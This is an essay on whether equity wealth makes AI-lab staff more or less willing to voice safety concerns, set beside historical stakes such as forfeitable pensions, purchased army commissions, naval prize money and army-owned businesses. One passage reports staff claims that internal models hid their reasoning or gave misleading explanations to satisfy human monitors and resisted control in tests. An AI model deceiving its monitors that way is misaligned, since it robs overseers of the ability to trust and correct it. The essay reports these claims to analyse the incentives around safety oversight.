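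Some colleagues who stayed agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless stronger regulation or an agreement between companies slowed development.

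Another response, quoted by Fortune (2026), was that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more equity, so this is some evidence against the idea that large stakes make people ignore the danger. But it is one person's impression, and senior staff also know more about the most capable models, which could explain their concern.

Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether staying helps. Hubinger may think he can make Anthropic's models safer from inside, and leaving would probably also cost him a lot of money. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters, and he may not be able to either, since the advisers in the company-sale experiment judged their own bias so badly.

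### Do large fortunes silence staff?

About ten weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, Hubinger, a senior researcher there, admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence. His statement could have worried investors, and although his holding isn't public, he probably had a lot to lose. This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that equity keeps employees from objecting.

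Hubinger did not criticise Anthropic's leaders, however, or object to a particular model. Dario Amodei had also given a high estimate of the danger, so Hubinger was unlikely to lose his job for giving a lower one. Investors don't seem to have minded much, since the shares opened well above the offer price. An employee who said that their company's next model had failed a test and should not go on sale would take a much bigger risk, because saying so could cost the company the revenue from that model and might reveal confidential information.

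The Anthropic and OpenAI staff who spoke to Axios in November 2026 gave more pointed warnings, but did so anonymously. Axios reported that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Daily Sabah adds that some of the staff wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problem.

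The report came out five days after Anthropic's listing, when its staff could not yet sell most of their shares. Anonymity could protect the sources' jobs and unvested equity, but not the share price. Any Anthropic shareholders among them therefore accepted some risk to their wealth. Anthropic's shares fell that day amid the wider slump in technology shares, and the warnings may have played no part.

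They may have stayed anonymous because they feared losing unvested equity. They may also have feared lawsuits, angry colleagues or trouble finding another job, which staff without equity could fear too. Like many of the employees who exposed fraud in Dyck and colleagues' study, they spoke out anonymously.

Anonymity makes such warnings less useful because outsiders can't check what each person saw or whether they own shares in the company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, but Congress can't question them without knowing who they are.

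The roughly two dozen people who spoke to Axios are well under 1% of the two companies' staff. We can't conclude that equity kept the rest quiet, because many of them may disagree with the warnings, may have raised their concerns internally or may never have met a reporter. Internal objections can work. OpenAI's researchers, for example, persuaded the company to halt GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Does vested wealth free people to speak?

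The same loss hurts a richer employee less. For example, two employees might each forfeit $4 million of unvested equity by resigning. If one has $1 million of other wealth, their total would fall from $5 million to $1 million. If the other has already sold $20 million of shares, their total would fall from $24 million to $20 million. With the logarithmic utility from the earlier examples, the loss is about nine times as painful for the first employee (ln 5 is 1.61, and ln 1.2 is 0.18).

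The best evidence for this comes from much poorer workers. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied what happened after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were probably not all trivial. The effects were concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, which is what we would expect if the benefits made people less afraid of it.

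This study has an advantage over research on options, because individual employers don't set unemployment benefits and so can't raise them to reward loyal staff. But unlike the value of equity, the benefits don't depend on how well the old employer does. An employee who keeps $20 million of company shares still has a reason to avoid hurting the share price, which goes away if they sell the shares for cash.

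Coxon's case fits the theory, since he had OpenAI equity to fall back on, but Kokotajlo's does not, because he spoke out when he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, and both people may be unusually willing to make sacrifices.

If having money makes employees more willing to object, the OpenAI staff who each sold $30 million of shares in 2025 should have objected more than their colleagues did. The public can't check this because it doesn't know who they are.

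Even that comparison would be flawed, because someone with a large vested fortune has usually stayed at the company for years, and colleagues who were more worried may have left before they could build one. The rich employees who remain might therefore be quiet because they are content. Companies can also grant new equity as the old equity vests, so employees may become richer without ever reaching a point where leaving costs them little.

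### How much power do researchers have?

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers are better placed than executives to make AI safer, partly because few people can do their work. One AI specialist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model, though the number had grown. The commentary also argues that researchers have less reason than executives to maximise the share price, have less ego at stake in changing their minds and may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values.

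The point about the share price is only partly convincing. Brockman could lose nearly $30 billion and a researcher only $10 million, but the researcher may have just as large a fraction of their wealth in the company. The commentary dates from early 2025, before many AI employees' stakes grew so large. The companies have since hired thousands of people and now use AI for more of their own research, which may make individual researchers easier to replace.

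The events of 2023 showed that staff can force a company to change course when nearly all of them act together. Getting them to act together over safety would be harder. In 2023 their equity gave them a shared reason to join the revolt, but anyone who resigned to oppose a profitable release would give up their own unvested equity, while everyone would share the benefit of a safer release. If only one person left, the company could hire a replacement, as the commentary acknowledges.

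Coxon asked researchers to use their position to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that the technology was coming anyway. Some current employees have since put their names to calls for a slower pace. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, supported the petition Pacing the Frontier, writing that the speed of AI development pressures companies to cut corners. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, particularly when the chief executive has published essays with a similar message.

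### What the law protects

American law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and releasing an unsafe AI model may not be one of them. Mondaq explains that a federal workplace-safety law bars employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns, file complaints or take part in an official investigation. But that law is about dangers at work and would not obviously cover a model that endangers the public.

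The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud. An Anthropic employee might qualify for reporting that the company had misled investors about a model's safety. They probably would not qualify for reporting a release they considered reckless if the company had described its risks honestly. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the act's protections led more employees to expose fraud. Some newer state laws specifically protect AI staff who report serious dangers.

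California also limits how far an exit agreement can stop former employees from discussing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. That protection usually wouldn't cover general criticism of a company's research as unsafe.

These laws help much less with lost future equity. An employee fired for making a protected report can usually claim lost pay, and could argue that this includes equity that would have vested. A court would then have to decide how long they would have stayed and what the shares would have been worth, which is especially hard at a private company. Someone who resigns in protest, as Coxon did, has usually suffered no retaliation in the legal sense and would have no claim to the equity they left behind.

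## How have governments used money and property to bind officers and elites?

Governments depend on people they can't watch all the time, such as inspectors, army officers and naval captains. To keep them honest or loyal, rulers have promised pensions they could withhold, let officers buy and resell their posts, and shared out the proceeds of captured ships. These arrangements worked best when people expected to lose something if they misbehaved and trusted the government to pay them if they didn't. American officers who no longer trusted a pension promise came close to mutiny in 1783. Some armies that own businesses have removed the governments they served.

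### A pension as a bond

A bond here is a sum that someone loses if they break the rules. Becker and Stigler (1974) argued in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* that a pension can serve as a bond if the government takes it away from officials who accept bribes.

Suppose a restaurant owner offers a health inspector $10,000 to ignore a violation, and there is a 10% chance that an auditor will find out. If that happens, the inspector loses both the bribe and the pension. Taking the bribe brings in $9,000 on average (90% of $10,000), so the pension has to be worth at least $90,000 for the average loss to be as large. For a bribe b and a probability of detection p, the sum at stake must be at least:

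b × (1 − p) / p

Olken derives the same formula in *Corruption Lecture* for the extra wages that would keep an official honest. The required sum rises steeply as detection becomes less likely, from $10,000 if auditors catch half of all bribes to $990,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

An ordinary pension gives new recruits little to lose, because they have hardly begun to earn it. Becker and Stigler therefore proposed that officials pay an entrance fee when they took the job. The government would pay them interest on the fee every year and return it as a pension when they retired. At 5% interest, the inspector would pay $90,000, receive an extra $4,500 a year and get the $90,000 back at retirement. The inspector would have the full sum at stake from the first day, and taxpayers wouldn't have to pay more than the going wage.

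A government could in theory save money by making the fee enormous and rarely checking anyone's work, but few people could pay $990,000 to become a health inspector. Olken also points out that a high fee would tempt the state to dismiss honest workers and keep their money. Private employers don't combine huge penalties with rare checks either. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why companies spend so much on monitoring staff when heavy penalties would cost less. Their most plausible answers were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale.

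A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky supports the theory's prediction that pay and monitoring work together. In September 1996 the city began to monitor what its hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% during the first nine months, when monitoring was strictest. They rose somewhat as monitoring relaxed, but stayed 9.7% below their original level. Purchasing officers' pay made no clear difference to prices before monitoring began or when it was strictest. It mattered only in the later phase, when an officer whose pay was 10% higher relative to other available jobs bought supplies for roughly 2.5% less. This fits the formula, because higher pay deters corruption only if officers might be caught, and strict monitoring deters even badly paid officers.

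"Detection" in the formula has to mean detection that leads to punishment. When Olken raised the chance of a government audit of Indonesian village road projects from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and irregular tenders, which didn't prove theft. An official who expects that kind of audit may still expect to keep the pension.

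Officials may fear losing dishonest income as well as honest income. Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that when officials in an Indian employment scheme could steal more from one type of project, they stole less from another. They apparently didn't want to lose a job that would let them steal so much later.

Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the theory to misconduct by American police officers, including excessive force. They warn that many state and city pension funds are badly underfunded. An underfunded pension is a weaker bond, because an officer who doubts it will be paid has less to lose by misbehaving.

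### Buying a commission

The British army had something close to Becker and Stigler's entrance fee. From the 1680s to 1871, most infantry and cavalry officers bought their first commission, which gave them their rank, and paid again for each promotion up to lieutenant colonel. In the 18th century, a lieutenant's commission cost £500, a captain's £1,500, a major's £2,600 and a lieutenant colonel's £3,500, according to Revolutionary War Journal's *American Revolution Officer Commissions*. Officers sold their old commission when they bought the next, so a captain needed another £1,100 to become a major. When officers retired, they sold their last commission and lived on the proceeds.

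Promotion depended on seniority as well as money. The army offered a vacancy first to the most senior officer in the rank below, and if he couldn't afford it, to the next in line. Slater, a historian of the campaign to reform the system, estimates that purchase accounted for about three-quarters of commissions in the 19th century. Buyers commonly paid more than the official price. This was illegal, but no government managed to stop it.

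An officer could lose this money through misconduct. According to Hansard, the war secretary told Parliament in 1879 that a court martial that dismissed an officer could also order him to forfeit the whole official value of his commission. In that respect, a commission worked like Becker and Stigler's bond.

An officer could also lose the value of his commission by dying of an illness. His post then passed free of charge to the next man in line, and his family got nothing for it. But if he died in battle, his widow received both the value of the commission and a pension. She lost the commission money if he died more than six months after being wounded. In an 1871 debate recorded in Hansard, Sir Tollemache Sinclair said that his sister had lost £5,000 when her husband, a major, died of smallpox. She received a pension of £70 a year.

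The exception meant that an officer who risked his life in battle wasn't also risking his family's money. But sick officers had a strong reason to sell at once, so the army demanded a medical certificate and required the seller to survive six weeks after applying. One young officer withdrew his application on a doctor's advice and died two weeks later, so his widow lost everything he had paid for his commission.

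In July 1871, after the House of Lords held up its bill, the government used a royal warrant to end the purchase of officers' commissions. Parliament then passed an act that repaid officers when they retired, but kept the rule that an officer who died forfeited his commission. Until then another officer had usually benefited from the forfeited commission, but now the state saved the money. Between the end of October 1871 and June 1875, 170 officers with saleable commissions died. Hansard gives the official value of those commissions as up to £243,600, or roughly £1,400 each. Major General Sir Percy Herbert had warned in the 1871 debate that a government should not have a financial interest in the deaths of its servants. He didn't think a minister would keep officers at an unhealthy station to save money, but he thought the rule would cause resentment. The Commons voted 186 to 130 against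 a proposal to pay the widows. Whoever holds a bond gains when its owner forfeits it, a problem Olken raises about entrance fees.

### Why purchase suited the state

Allen (1998) argues in *Compatible Incentives and the Purchase of Military Commissions* that the purchase system was efficient because it helped the army select suitable officers and gave them good reasons to do their jobs. The practice looks like corruption to modern readers.

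The economist David Friedman explains the reasoning in *History, Institutions and Economics*, a discussion of Allen's later book. A commission cost far more than an officer's salary could justify, presumably because officers also hoped for loot and for rewards from the Crown after a victory. Someone who expected to be good at war would expect more of both, and so would bid more. An officer who turned out to be bad at it could sell his commission and leave. Because commissions were for a particular regiment, a commander who planned to retire had a reason to keep his regiment in good condition, so that his commission would sell for a higher price.

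The system was also cheap for the state. The cost of living rose fourfold between 1750 and 1850 while officers' pay hardly changed, according to Slater, and the state could avoid paying pensions because retiring officers got money from their successors. Sinclair told Parliament that a captain's pay came to £60 a year after deducting the interest on his commission and the cost of insuring his life.

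Allen's argument about selection is weaker than his argument about cost. The price a man could pay depended on his family's wealth as well as his talent, and nobody knew how talented he was before his first battle. Purchase could also weaken discipline. In 1793 Sir James Craig, a senior officer with the British force in Flanders, complained that no young officer cared whether his commanders approved of his conduct, because his friends could give him £1,000 for his next promotion (Woodall, *The Abolition of Purchase in the British Army*). The threat of forfeiture might deter such an officer from a serious crime, but it didn't make him study his profession.

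Defenders of the purchase of commissions cared more about loyalty than skill. The Duke of Wellington valued the system because it brought in men whose fortunes depended on the country as well as on their commissions, and he thought such men would never become a mercenary army. The commission was thus only a small part of an officer's stake, since a landowner's son who helped overthrow the established order would endanger the family estate.

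This kind of stake secured officers' loyalty to the social order, but not always to the ruler. Charles II formally approved the purchase of commissions in 1684. Four years later, when William of Orange landed in England to challenge James II, John Churchill and several other senior officers deserted to William. They kept their property and careers under the new regime, and Churchill became Duke of Marlborough. A commission could tie an officer to a particular king only if the officer expected that king's successor to take it away.

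### The unpaid pension at Newburgh

In 1780, during the war for independence from Britain, Congress promised officers of the American Continental Army half pay for life once the war ended. By early 1783 the fighting was almost over, Congress was nearly bankrupt, and many officers doubted they would ever get the money. Most hadn't received their ordinary pay for months, and some hadn't been paid for years, according to the introduction to Washington's speech in Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address*.

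Representatives of the army camped near Newburgh, New York, had asked Congress to replace the pension with a lump sum, but Congress sent the question back for further discussion. Samuel Shaw, an officer whose journals survive, thought this answer unsatisfactory but recorded that it and the prospect of peace kept the army quiet for the time being.

On March 10 an anonymous address to the officers began to circulate in the camp. Its author, a fellow officer, warned that if Congress treated them this badly while it needed them to fight, they could expect even worse once the army disbanded. He suggested they threaten that if the war continued, they would withdraw to unsettled country and leave Congress to defend itself, and that if peace came, they would refuse to lay down their arms until Congress paid them.

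George Washington, the commander-in-chief, called a meeting for March 15 and attacked both ideas. In his speech, which the National Constitution Center reproduces, he asked what would happen to the wives, children and farms the officers would leave undefended if they marched into the wilderness. The officers dropped the plan and agreed to work through Congress.

Later in March, Congress voted to replace half pay for life with five years of full pay. This equalled ten years of half pay, which was a good exchange for an old officer but less obviously so for a man of 25. Congress had no money for this either, so it issued certificates that promised payment later with interest. The certificates quickly lost value, according to Macmillan's history textbook. An officer who had to sell his for, say, a fifth of their face value would have exchanged a lifetime pension for one year's full pay.

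The 1780 pension promise had given officers an incentive to stay in the army and to want the United States to survive, because a defeated Congress would not pay them. That second incentive weakened as victory approached. Officers stopped fearing that a British victory would end their pension and began to fear that Congress would refuse to pay it. Congress also owed them money while they still commanded its army, which gave them bargaining power that they knew they would lose once they went home.

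The theory assumes that a pension keeps an official obedient because the government can withhold it for bad behaviour. The officers at Newburgh expected to lose their pensions even if they behaved well. It is unclear how close they came to mutiny, because the crisis ended within a week and some of the talk may have been meant only to frighten Congress. Washington's personal authority seems to have done more to end the crisis than any financial offer, since the officers backed down before Congress voted for the lump sum.

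### Prize money

The Royal Navy rewarded captains for what they captured. When a ship brought an enemy vessel into port, the navy sold the captured vessel and its cargo and divided the money among the captain, officers and crew. The admiral who had given the orders also got a share.

Prize money could be huge. In 1762 two British ships captured the Hermione, a Spanish ship carrying treasure from Peru. Each captain received about £65,000, enough to buy 18 lieutenant colonels' commissions, and each ordinary seaman got nearly £500.

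A pension discourages bad behaviour even when nobody can measure good work, but prize money encourages whatever brings in the most money. Allen (2002), in *The British Navy Rules*, argued that prize money drew captains away from what the navy wanted. A captain could earn as much from capturing a merchant ship as from capturing a warship, and he was much more likely to die fighting the warship.

Suppose either capture would pay the captain £5,000, but attacking the merchant ship carries a 1% risk of death and attacking the warship carries a 10% risk. If he wants £500 for each percentage point of risk, the merchant ship is worth £4,500 to him and the warship is worth nothing. The navy would have to pay him £9,500 for the warship to make him indifferent between them.

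Friedman asks why the navy didn't simply pay more for warships or less for merchant ships. The government did offer a bounty, called head money, of £5 for each man aboard an enemy warship. But a warship with 500 men would bring in only £2,500, shared among everyone on board the victor, which was far too little to close a gap like the one in the example.

The navy relied on rules and supervision instead. The captain, the first lieutenant and the sailing master (the senior warrant officer in charge of navigation) each kept a separate log, so the navy's commanders could compare three accounts of whether the ship had avoided a fight. A captain who showed too much interest in merchant ships might not get another command. Without one, he would spend years ashore on half pay with no chance of prize money, and plenty of other captains were usually ready to take his place.

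Allen thinks even the navy's battle tactics helped it supervise its captains. Warships fought in a line, each following the one ahead, so anyone who hung back left a gap that the admiral could see. British fleets also preferred to attack from upwind, which gave them more control over when the battle began and made it hard for a frightened captain to slip away, because the wind pushed him towards the enemy.

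The threat of a court martial backed these rules. In 1757 the navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost against a French fleet off Menorca. *Encouraging Others*, a study by Voth and Xu, found that officers with ties to Byng fought markedly better after his execution, but those who had other powerful friends to protect them did not. Both groups could earn prize money, so the difference suggests that captains responded to fear of punishment as well as hope of reward.

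In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2005) argues that Allen, like many economists who study institutions, wrongly treats the navy's rules as an efficient way to supervise its officers. A rule may survive because it suits powerful people, or because nobody has bothered to change it. Admirals, for example, had a reason to keep a system that gave them a share of other men's captures. But even if Farrell is right about why the rules existed, three separate logs would still have made it harder for a captain to lie about a battle.

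### Shareholders in Parliament

Governments have also needed the support of people who held no military rank. Allen extends the idea of a bond to the British aristocracy. He argues that country estates, classical educations and even duels were investments that would lose much of their value if an aristocrat lost the trust of the people who handed out government offices. Friedman finds this less convincing, because if the aim was to put money at risk, would-be aristocrats could have bought the navy a warship instead of laying out a park. He suspects that many of them built great houses because rich people like to show off.

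The evidence on shares is clearer, because historians can find out who owned them. In *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (2015), Saumitra Jha used 1,842 biographies to compare members of the English Parliament who had invested in overseas trading companies with those who hadn't. The study covers the years before and during the Civil War of the 1640s, when Parliament fought Charles I over control of the government.

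Before companies such as the East India Company began to sell shares, only merchants could easily profit from overseas trade. Shares let landowners with no trading experience invest too. These shareholders had good reason to distrust the king, who controlled foreign policy and the companies' privileges. In the 1630s, Charles I licensed a rival group to trade in areas that the East India Company considered its own. Landowners who held shares therefore had a new reason to want Parliament to limit the king's power.

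Jha found that shareholders, including those with no merchant background, were more likely to support Parliament. He concludes that shares helped to build a majority for reform by giving landowners and merchants, who otherwise wanted different things, a common interest in it. In this case, a financial stake made part of the elite less loyal to its ruler.

Another possible explanation is that the people who bought shares already disliked the king's policies. Some colonial companies attracted Puritans, Protestants who objected to the king's religious policy and might have opposed him anyway. Jha compared members with similar backgrounds to reduce this problem, but historians can't learn from biographies everything a 17th-century landowner believed before he invested.

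### Giving shares to Israeli voters

To get round this problem, Jha and Moses Shayo gave people shares at random before the Israeli election of March 2015 (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). Peace with the Palestinians was a major point of difference between the parties.

The researchers held a lottery among 1,345 Israelis who were likely to vote. About three-quarters received Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 or $100, and the rest formed a comparison group. Participants could trade for up to seven weeks and had a financial incentive to keep taking part. The researchers sent them only financial information, with no political messages or news.

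People who received assets were about four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They were also less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the damage conflict could do to the wider economy.

The participants can't have changed their votes to make money. If someone with $100 of shares thought a victory for the peace parties would raise the market by 10%, they would expect to gain $10 from it. Even with a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the election, voting for those parties would be worth a hundredth of a cent. Some participants also had to cash in their assets before election day, so their returns didn't depend on the result. Owning and trading the assets seems to have changed what people thought was good for the country.

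Trading may have done this by focusing people's attention. Someone who has to decide every week whether to sell an Israeli share will probably notice how the market reacts to violence. The results for Israeli and Palestinian assets are consistent with this. People with Palestinian assets were more likely to link the assets' value to peace, which should have made the effect stronger, but they were less engaged in the experiment.

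The size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison group had only about 300 people, so a simple difference in voting between the two groups could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction. Adjusting for how people had voted before makes the estimate more precise, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger than the published figure. Participants also reported their own votes, though they had little obvious reason to lie.

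Another limitation is that the experiment gave people an asset and a reason to trade it at the same time. Someone who inherited $100 of shares and forgot about them might not change their mind about anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small, actively managed stake can alter political judgement, but much weaker evidence that ownership alone can.

Yotam Margalit and Shayo (2021) ran a related experiment in England, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. They gave people money to invest over six weeks, and those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality. Both experiments therefore found that trading affects political views, but in different directions. Participants in Israel moved towards the left-wing parties because those were the ones that favoured the peace process, while those in England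 seem to have become more familiar with markets and less distrustful of them. It would be hard to predict from either experiment how other people would respond to a different asset.

Both experiments studied ordinary citizens who had small sums at stake and little power over the outcome. In seventeenth-century England, by contrast, the shareholders sat in Parliament and could protect their investments by changing the law. Officers can even use force to protect theirs.

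### Armies that own businesses

Some governments let their armed forces own companies. The companies can pay for soldiers' housing and officers' comforts without new taxes, and a ruler may hope they also keep the officers content. But they give officers a financial reason to defend the government only if the officers expect to lose the companies, or the income from them, under a new one.

Egypt's armed forces set up their main business agency in 1979, the year of the peace treaty with Israel, and expanded from farming and food into cement, fuel stations, roads and many other industries. Their businesses have benefited from conscript labour and tax exemptions. Outsiders don't know how large these businesses are. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a former general, said in 2016 that they made up no more than 2% of the economy, but some outside estimates have exceeded 40%.

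These interests did not make the army fight for President Hosni Mubarak, a former air force commander, when huge protests broke out in January 2011. After 18 days the generals forced him out and took power. Many observers have pointed to a financial motive, because Mubarak seemed to be preparing his son Gamal to succeed him. Gamal's allies were businessmen who favoured selling state companies, a policy that could have threatened the army's own companies. But the generals also faced enormous crowds and may have doubted that conscripts would shoot at the protesters.

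It is harder to explain by money why the generals then removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, after another wave of mass protests. Morsi, an Islamist elected in 2012, had approved a constitution that kept the military's budget largely outside parliament's control and reserved the post of defence minister for an officer. If protecting its businesses had been the army's main concern, he had already offered it a good deal. The officers may not have trusted him to keep to it, or they may have cared more about security, ideology or their own power.

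Myanmar's army controls two conglomerates, founded in the 1990s, with interests in mining, banking, beer, tobacco and many other industries. One of them, Myanmar Economic Holdings, spreads its profits unusually widely. According to records that Amnesty International obtained for *Military Ltd* (2020), the company's shareholders included more than 380,000 serving and retired soldiers, as well as military units, and the units received most of the dividends.

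From 2011 the generals gradually shared power with civilians, under a constitution that gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and a veto over constitutional change. The conglomerates kept operating after Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election. The party won again by a landslide in November 2020. The army alleged fraud and seized power on February 1, 2021.

The companies may have given the generals something to defend, but the coup hurt those companies. The Japanese brewer Kirin announced within days that it would end its partnership with Myanmar Economic Holdings, and in March the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the conglomerates. Generals who cared only about dividends would have had good reason not to overthrow the elected government. But if the generals feared that civilians would eventually take control of the army and its companies, they might have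 thought the losses worth accepting.

Two countries are too few to show whether owning businesses affects an army's likelihood of staging a coup, since many armies with businesses have never staged one and many without them have. In *Loyalty for Sale?*, Gabriel Leon (2014) compared many countries, but he studied military budgets rather than army-owned companies. He found that coups were more likely where military spending was low relative to the economy, and that spending rose more after successful coups than after failed ones.

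Countries where officers try to seize power probably differ in many ways from countries where they don't. Comparing successful coups with failed ones reduces this problem, because officers made an attempt in both cases and luck often decides which attempts succeed. Leon concludes that officers may stage coups partly to get more money. If so, a government can reduce the danger by paying them more, but this also teaches them that threats are profitable, much as Congress did when it improved its offer after Newburgh.

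An army that owns companies is more independent of the government than one that relies on its budget. The government can cut the military's budget, so officers who depend on it have a reason to stay on good terms with the government. An army with its own cement works and banks can pay for some of what it wants without asking the government. It also has assets that a reforming government might try to tax, regulate or sell.

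A business can bind officers to a government only if they would lose the business were that government to fall. In Egypt and Myanmar, the army kept its companies through each change of government, and officers had good reason to expect this because no civilian politician was strong enough to take the companies away. Ownership gave officers a reason to protect the army's position under any ruler, sometimes by replacing the ruler.

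## How does company equity differ from the stakes governments give?

Equity in an AI company gives its holder a reason to want growth, whereas a pension that the employer can withdraw for misconduct gives its holder a reason to obey the rules and to want the employer to survive. In this respect equity is more like prize money than a pension, though people who leave lose their unvested equity, as they can lose pension benefits.

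| Stake | What makes it pay | Conduct that forfeits it | Can the holder sell it? | Who else suffers if the holder gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's forfeitable pension | Long service and a government able to pay | Proven misconduct | No | The public |
| Purchased commission | Promotion and resale on retirement | An offence that leads a court martial to dismiss the officer | Yes, usually to the next officer in line | The officer's soldiers and the country |
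| Prize money | Capturing valuable ships | None for past prizes, but a poor captain may get no more ships | No need, because it arrives as cash | The crew and anyone the navy fails to protect |
| Army's business holdings | Profits and the army's continued power | Usually none for the army; in Myanmar, desertion or dismissal for a soldier | A serving soldier in Myanmar has to keep a stake | Citizens |
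| Equity in an AI company | A higher share price | Leaving before it vests | Yes, once vested, at permitted times | Customers and the public |

### Survival and growth

The difference matters most when a release hurts outsiders but the company survives. Take the company from the earlier example, which is worth 95 after a delay and 120 after a successful release. Suppose the release injures people and the company pays 2 in fines, leaving it worth 118. Two evaluators had approved the release after ignoring a worrying test result. One owns $1 million of shares, and the other has a $1 million pension that the company can withdraw for misconduct.

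The shareholder's stake rises to $1.24 million, only $21,000 less than if nobody had been hurt. The other evaluator gains nothing from the release. If there is a 10% chance that an inquiry will find the ignored test, that evaluator loses $100,000 on average.

Ordinary vesting rules can even leave the more careful person worse off. Under the usual four-year schedule, an evaluator who approves a dangerous model and stays for four years keeps the whole award, while one who resigns in protest after 11 months gets nothing.

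Company equity and government stakes also differ in who can take them away. The government that pays a health inspector's pension is supposed to represent the people who eat in the restaurants, so it has some reason to punish an inspector who endangers them. An AI company sets the terms of its own equity, and the people its models might harm have no say in whether an evaluator who misjudged a danger keeps the shares.

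### How far equity resembles prize money

Prize money and equity can both make someone very rich after a success, without an equally large loss after a failure. International Business Times Australia reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received 14 million options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30. It says Reuters puts their value at roughly $1 billion before tax and exercise costs.

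Prize money and company equity both let an employer offer huge rewards without paying for them out of its own budget. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, compares prize money to a lottery and notes that the enemy paid for it. With equity, the money comes from the investors who eventually buy the shares, so a young company can promise an engineer far more than it could afford in salary.

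A naval captain kept his prize money even if the navy lost its next battle, whereas an employee who still holds shares can lose money when an old decision turns out badly. Selling shares reduces this difference, because staff keep the proceeds even if the company later does badly.

The navy also relied on more than prizes. Allen credits its success against the French to rules that gave captains better reasons to fight, and argues that better ships and training can't explain it. Those rules worked partly because the navy could easily replace a captain. An AI company has less power over a leading researcher, who can probably find another well-paid job within weeks.

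### Soldiers with shares

The stakes in the table most like staff equity are Myanmar soldiers' shares in Myanmar Economic Holdings, one of the army's two conglomerates. Officers interviewed for Myanmar Now's *Junta acknowledges soldiers’ payouts from military conglomerate still missing* said that soldiers must buy and keep a stake whose size depends on their rank, and that the army deducts the cost from their salaries.

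The shares could pay very well. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, reports that the normal dividend was at least 30,000 kyats a year on a stake of 100,000. At that rate, a soldier would recover the cost in a little over three years. The average private received about 450,000 kyats in dividends, which implies a stake of no more than 1.5 million.

Soldiers can lose this income if they are disloyal. Justice For Myanmar, an activist group that campaigns against the army, cites the company's own 2010–11 report, which lists dividends withheld from deserters, dismissed soldiers and a major who had defected. Soldiers may buy more shares as they rise through the ranks, at 1,000 kyats each, the same price as when the company was founded.

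Staff at an AI company normally keep their vested shares whatever they say after leaving. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms threatened the vested equity of departing staff who criticized the company, which was much closer to the Myanmar army's practice.

Superiors also have less control over the size of an AI employee's stake. A soldier in Myanmar has to be promoted to get a larger stake, while the size of an early Anthropic employee's stake depended mostly on when they joined. Managers can still use new grants to influence what employees say.

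The soldiers' shares also depend on their commanders' willingness to pay. Myanmar Now reports that the junta admitted dividends from 2021 revenue were more than seven months late. Boycotts of the company's beer and cigarettes had cut its profits, but one officer told The Irrawaddy that the company was still profitable and that commanders had spent the money elsewhere. Like the American officers at Newburgh, the soldiers had a stake whose value depended on their rulers keeping a promise, whereas the value of vested shares in a listed company doesn't depend on such a promise.

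### Shareholders who have reason to be careful

Shareholders also lose if a disaster destroys the company. Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). That gives staff with shares a reason for caution, but staff with pensions have the same reason. The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A pension would also be worthless. The form of pay therefore makes little difference to the incentive to avoid the very worst outcome. It matters much more for a disaster that kills or impoverishes many outsiders but leaves the company in business.

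Some staff will also hold their equity for years, which makes them care about problems that appear late. Suppose an employee has $10 million of vested shares, and a release raises the price by 26%, from 95 to 120 in the example. Two years later a hidden fault emerges and the price falls by a fifth. If the employee has kept every share, they are only about $100,000 better off than if the company had delayed. Anthropic's staff can sell at most 45% of their shares by the time the selling window after the annual results opens. An employee who sold that much at the higher price would still be $1.24 million better off.

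Equity guards better against hidden faults when staff hold their shares for longer, but only if those faults eventually lower the share price. Harm to outsiders may never lower it.

A fixed pension's only advantage over company equity is that it gives nobody a reason to gamble on growth. A forfeitable pension gives evaluators a reason to be careful before a release, but also a reason to hide mistakes afterwards, because they might lose the pension by admitting an error in a report they signed last year. Governments have had worse problems with the stakes they give. The officers at Newburgh pressured Congress to protect their pensions, and army businesses may have given generals a reason to seize power.

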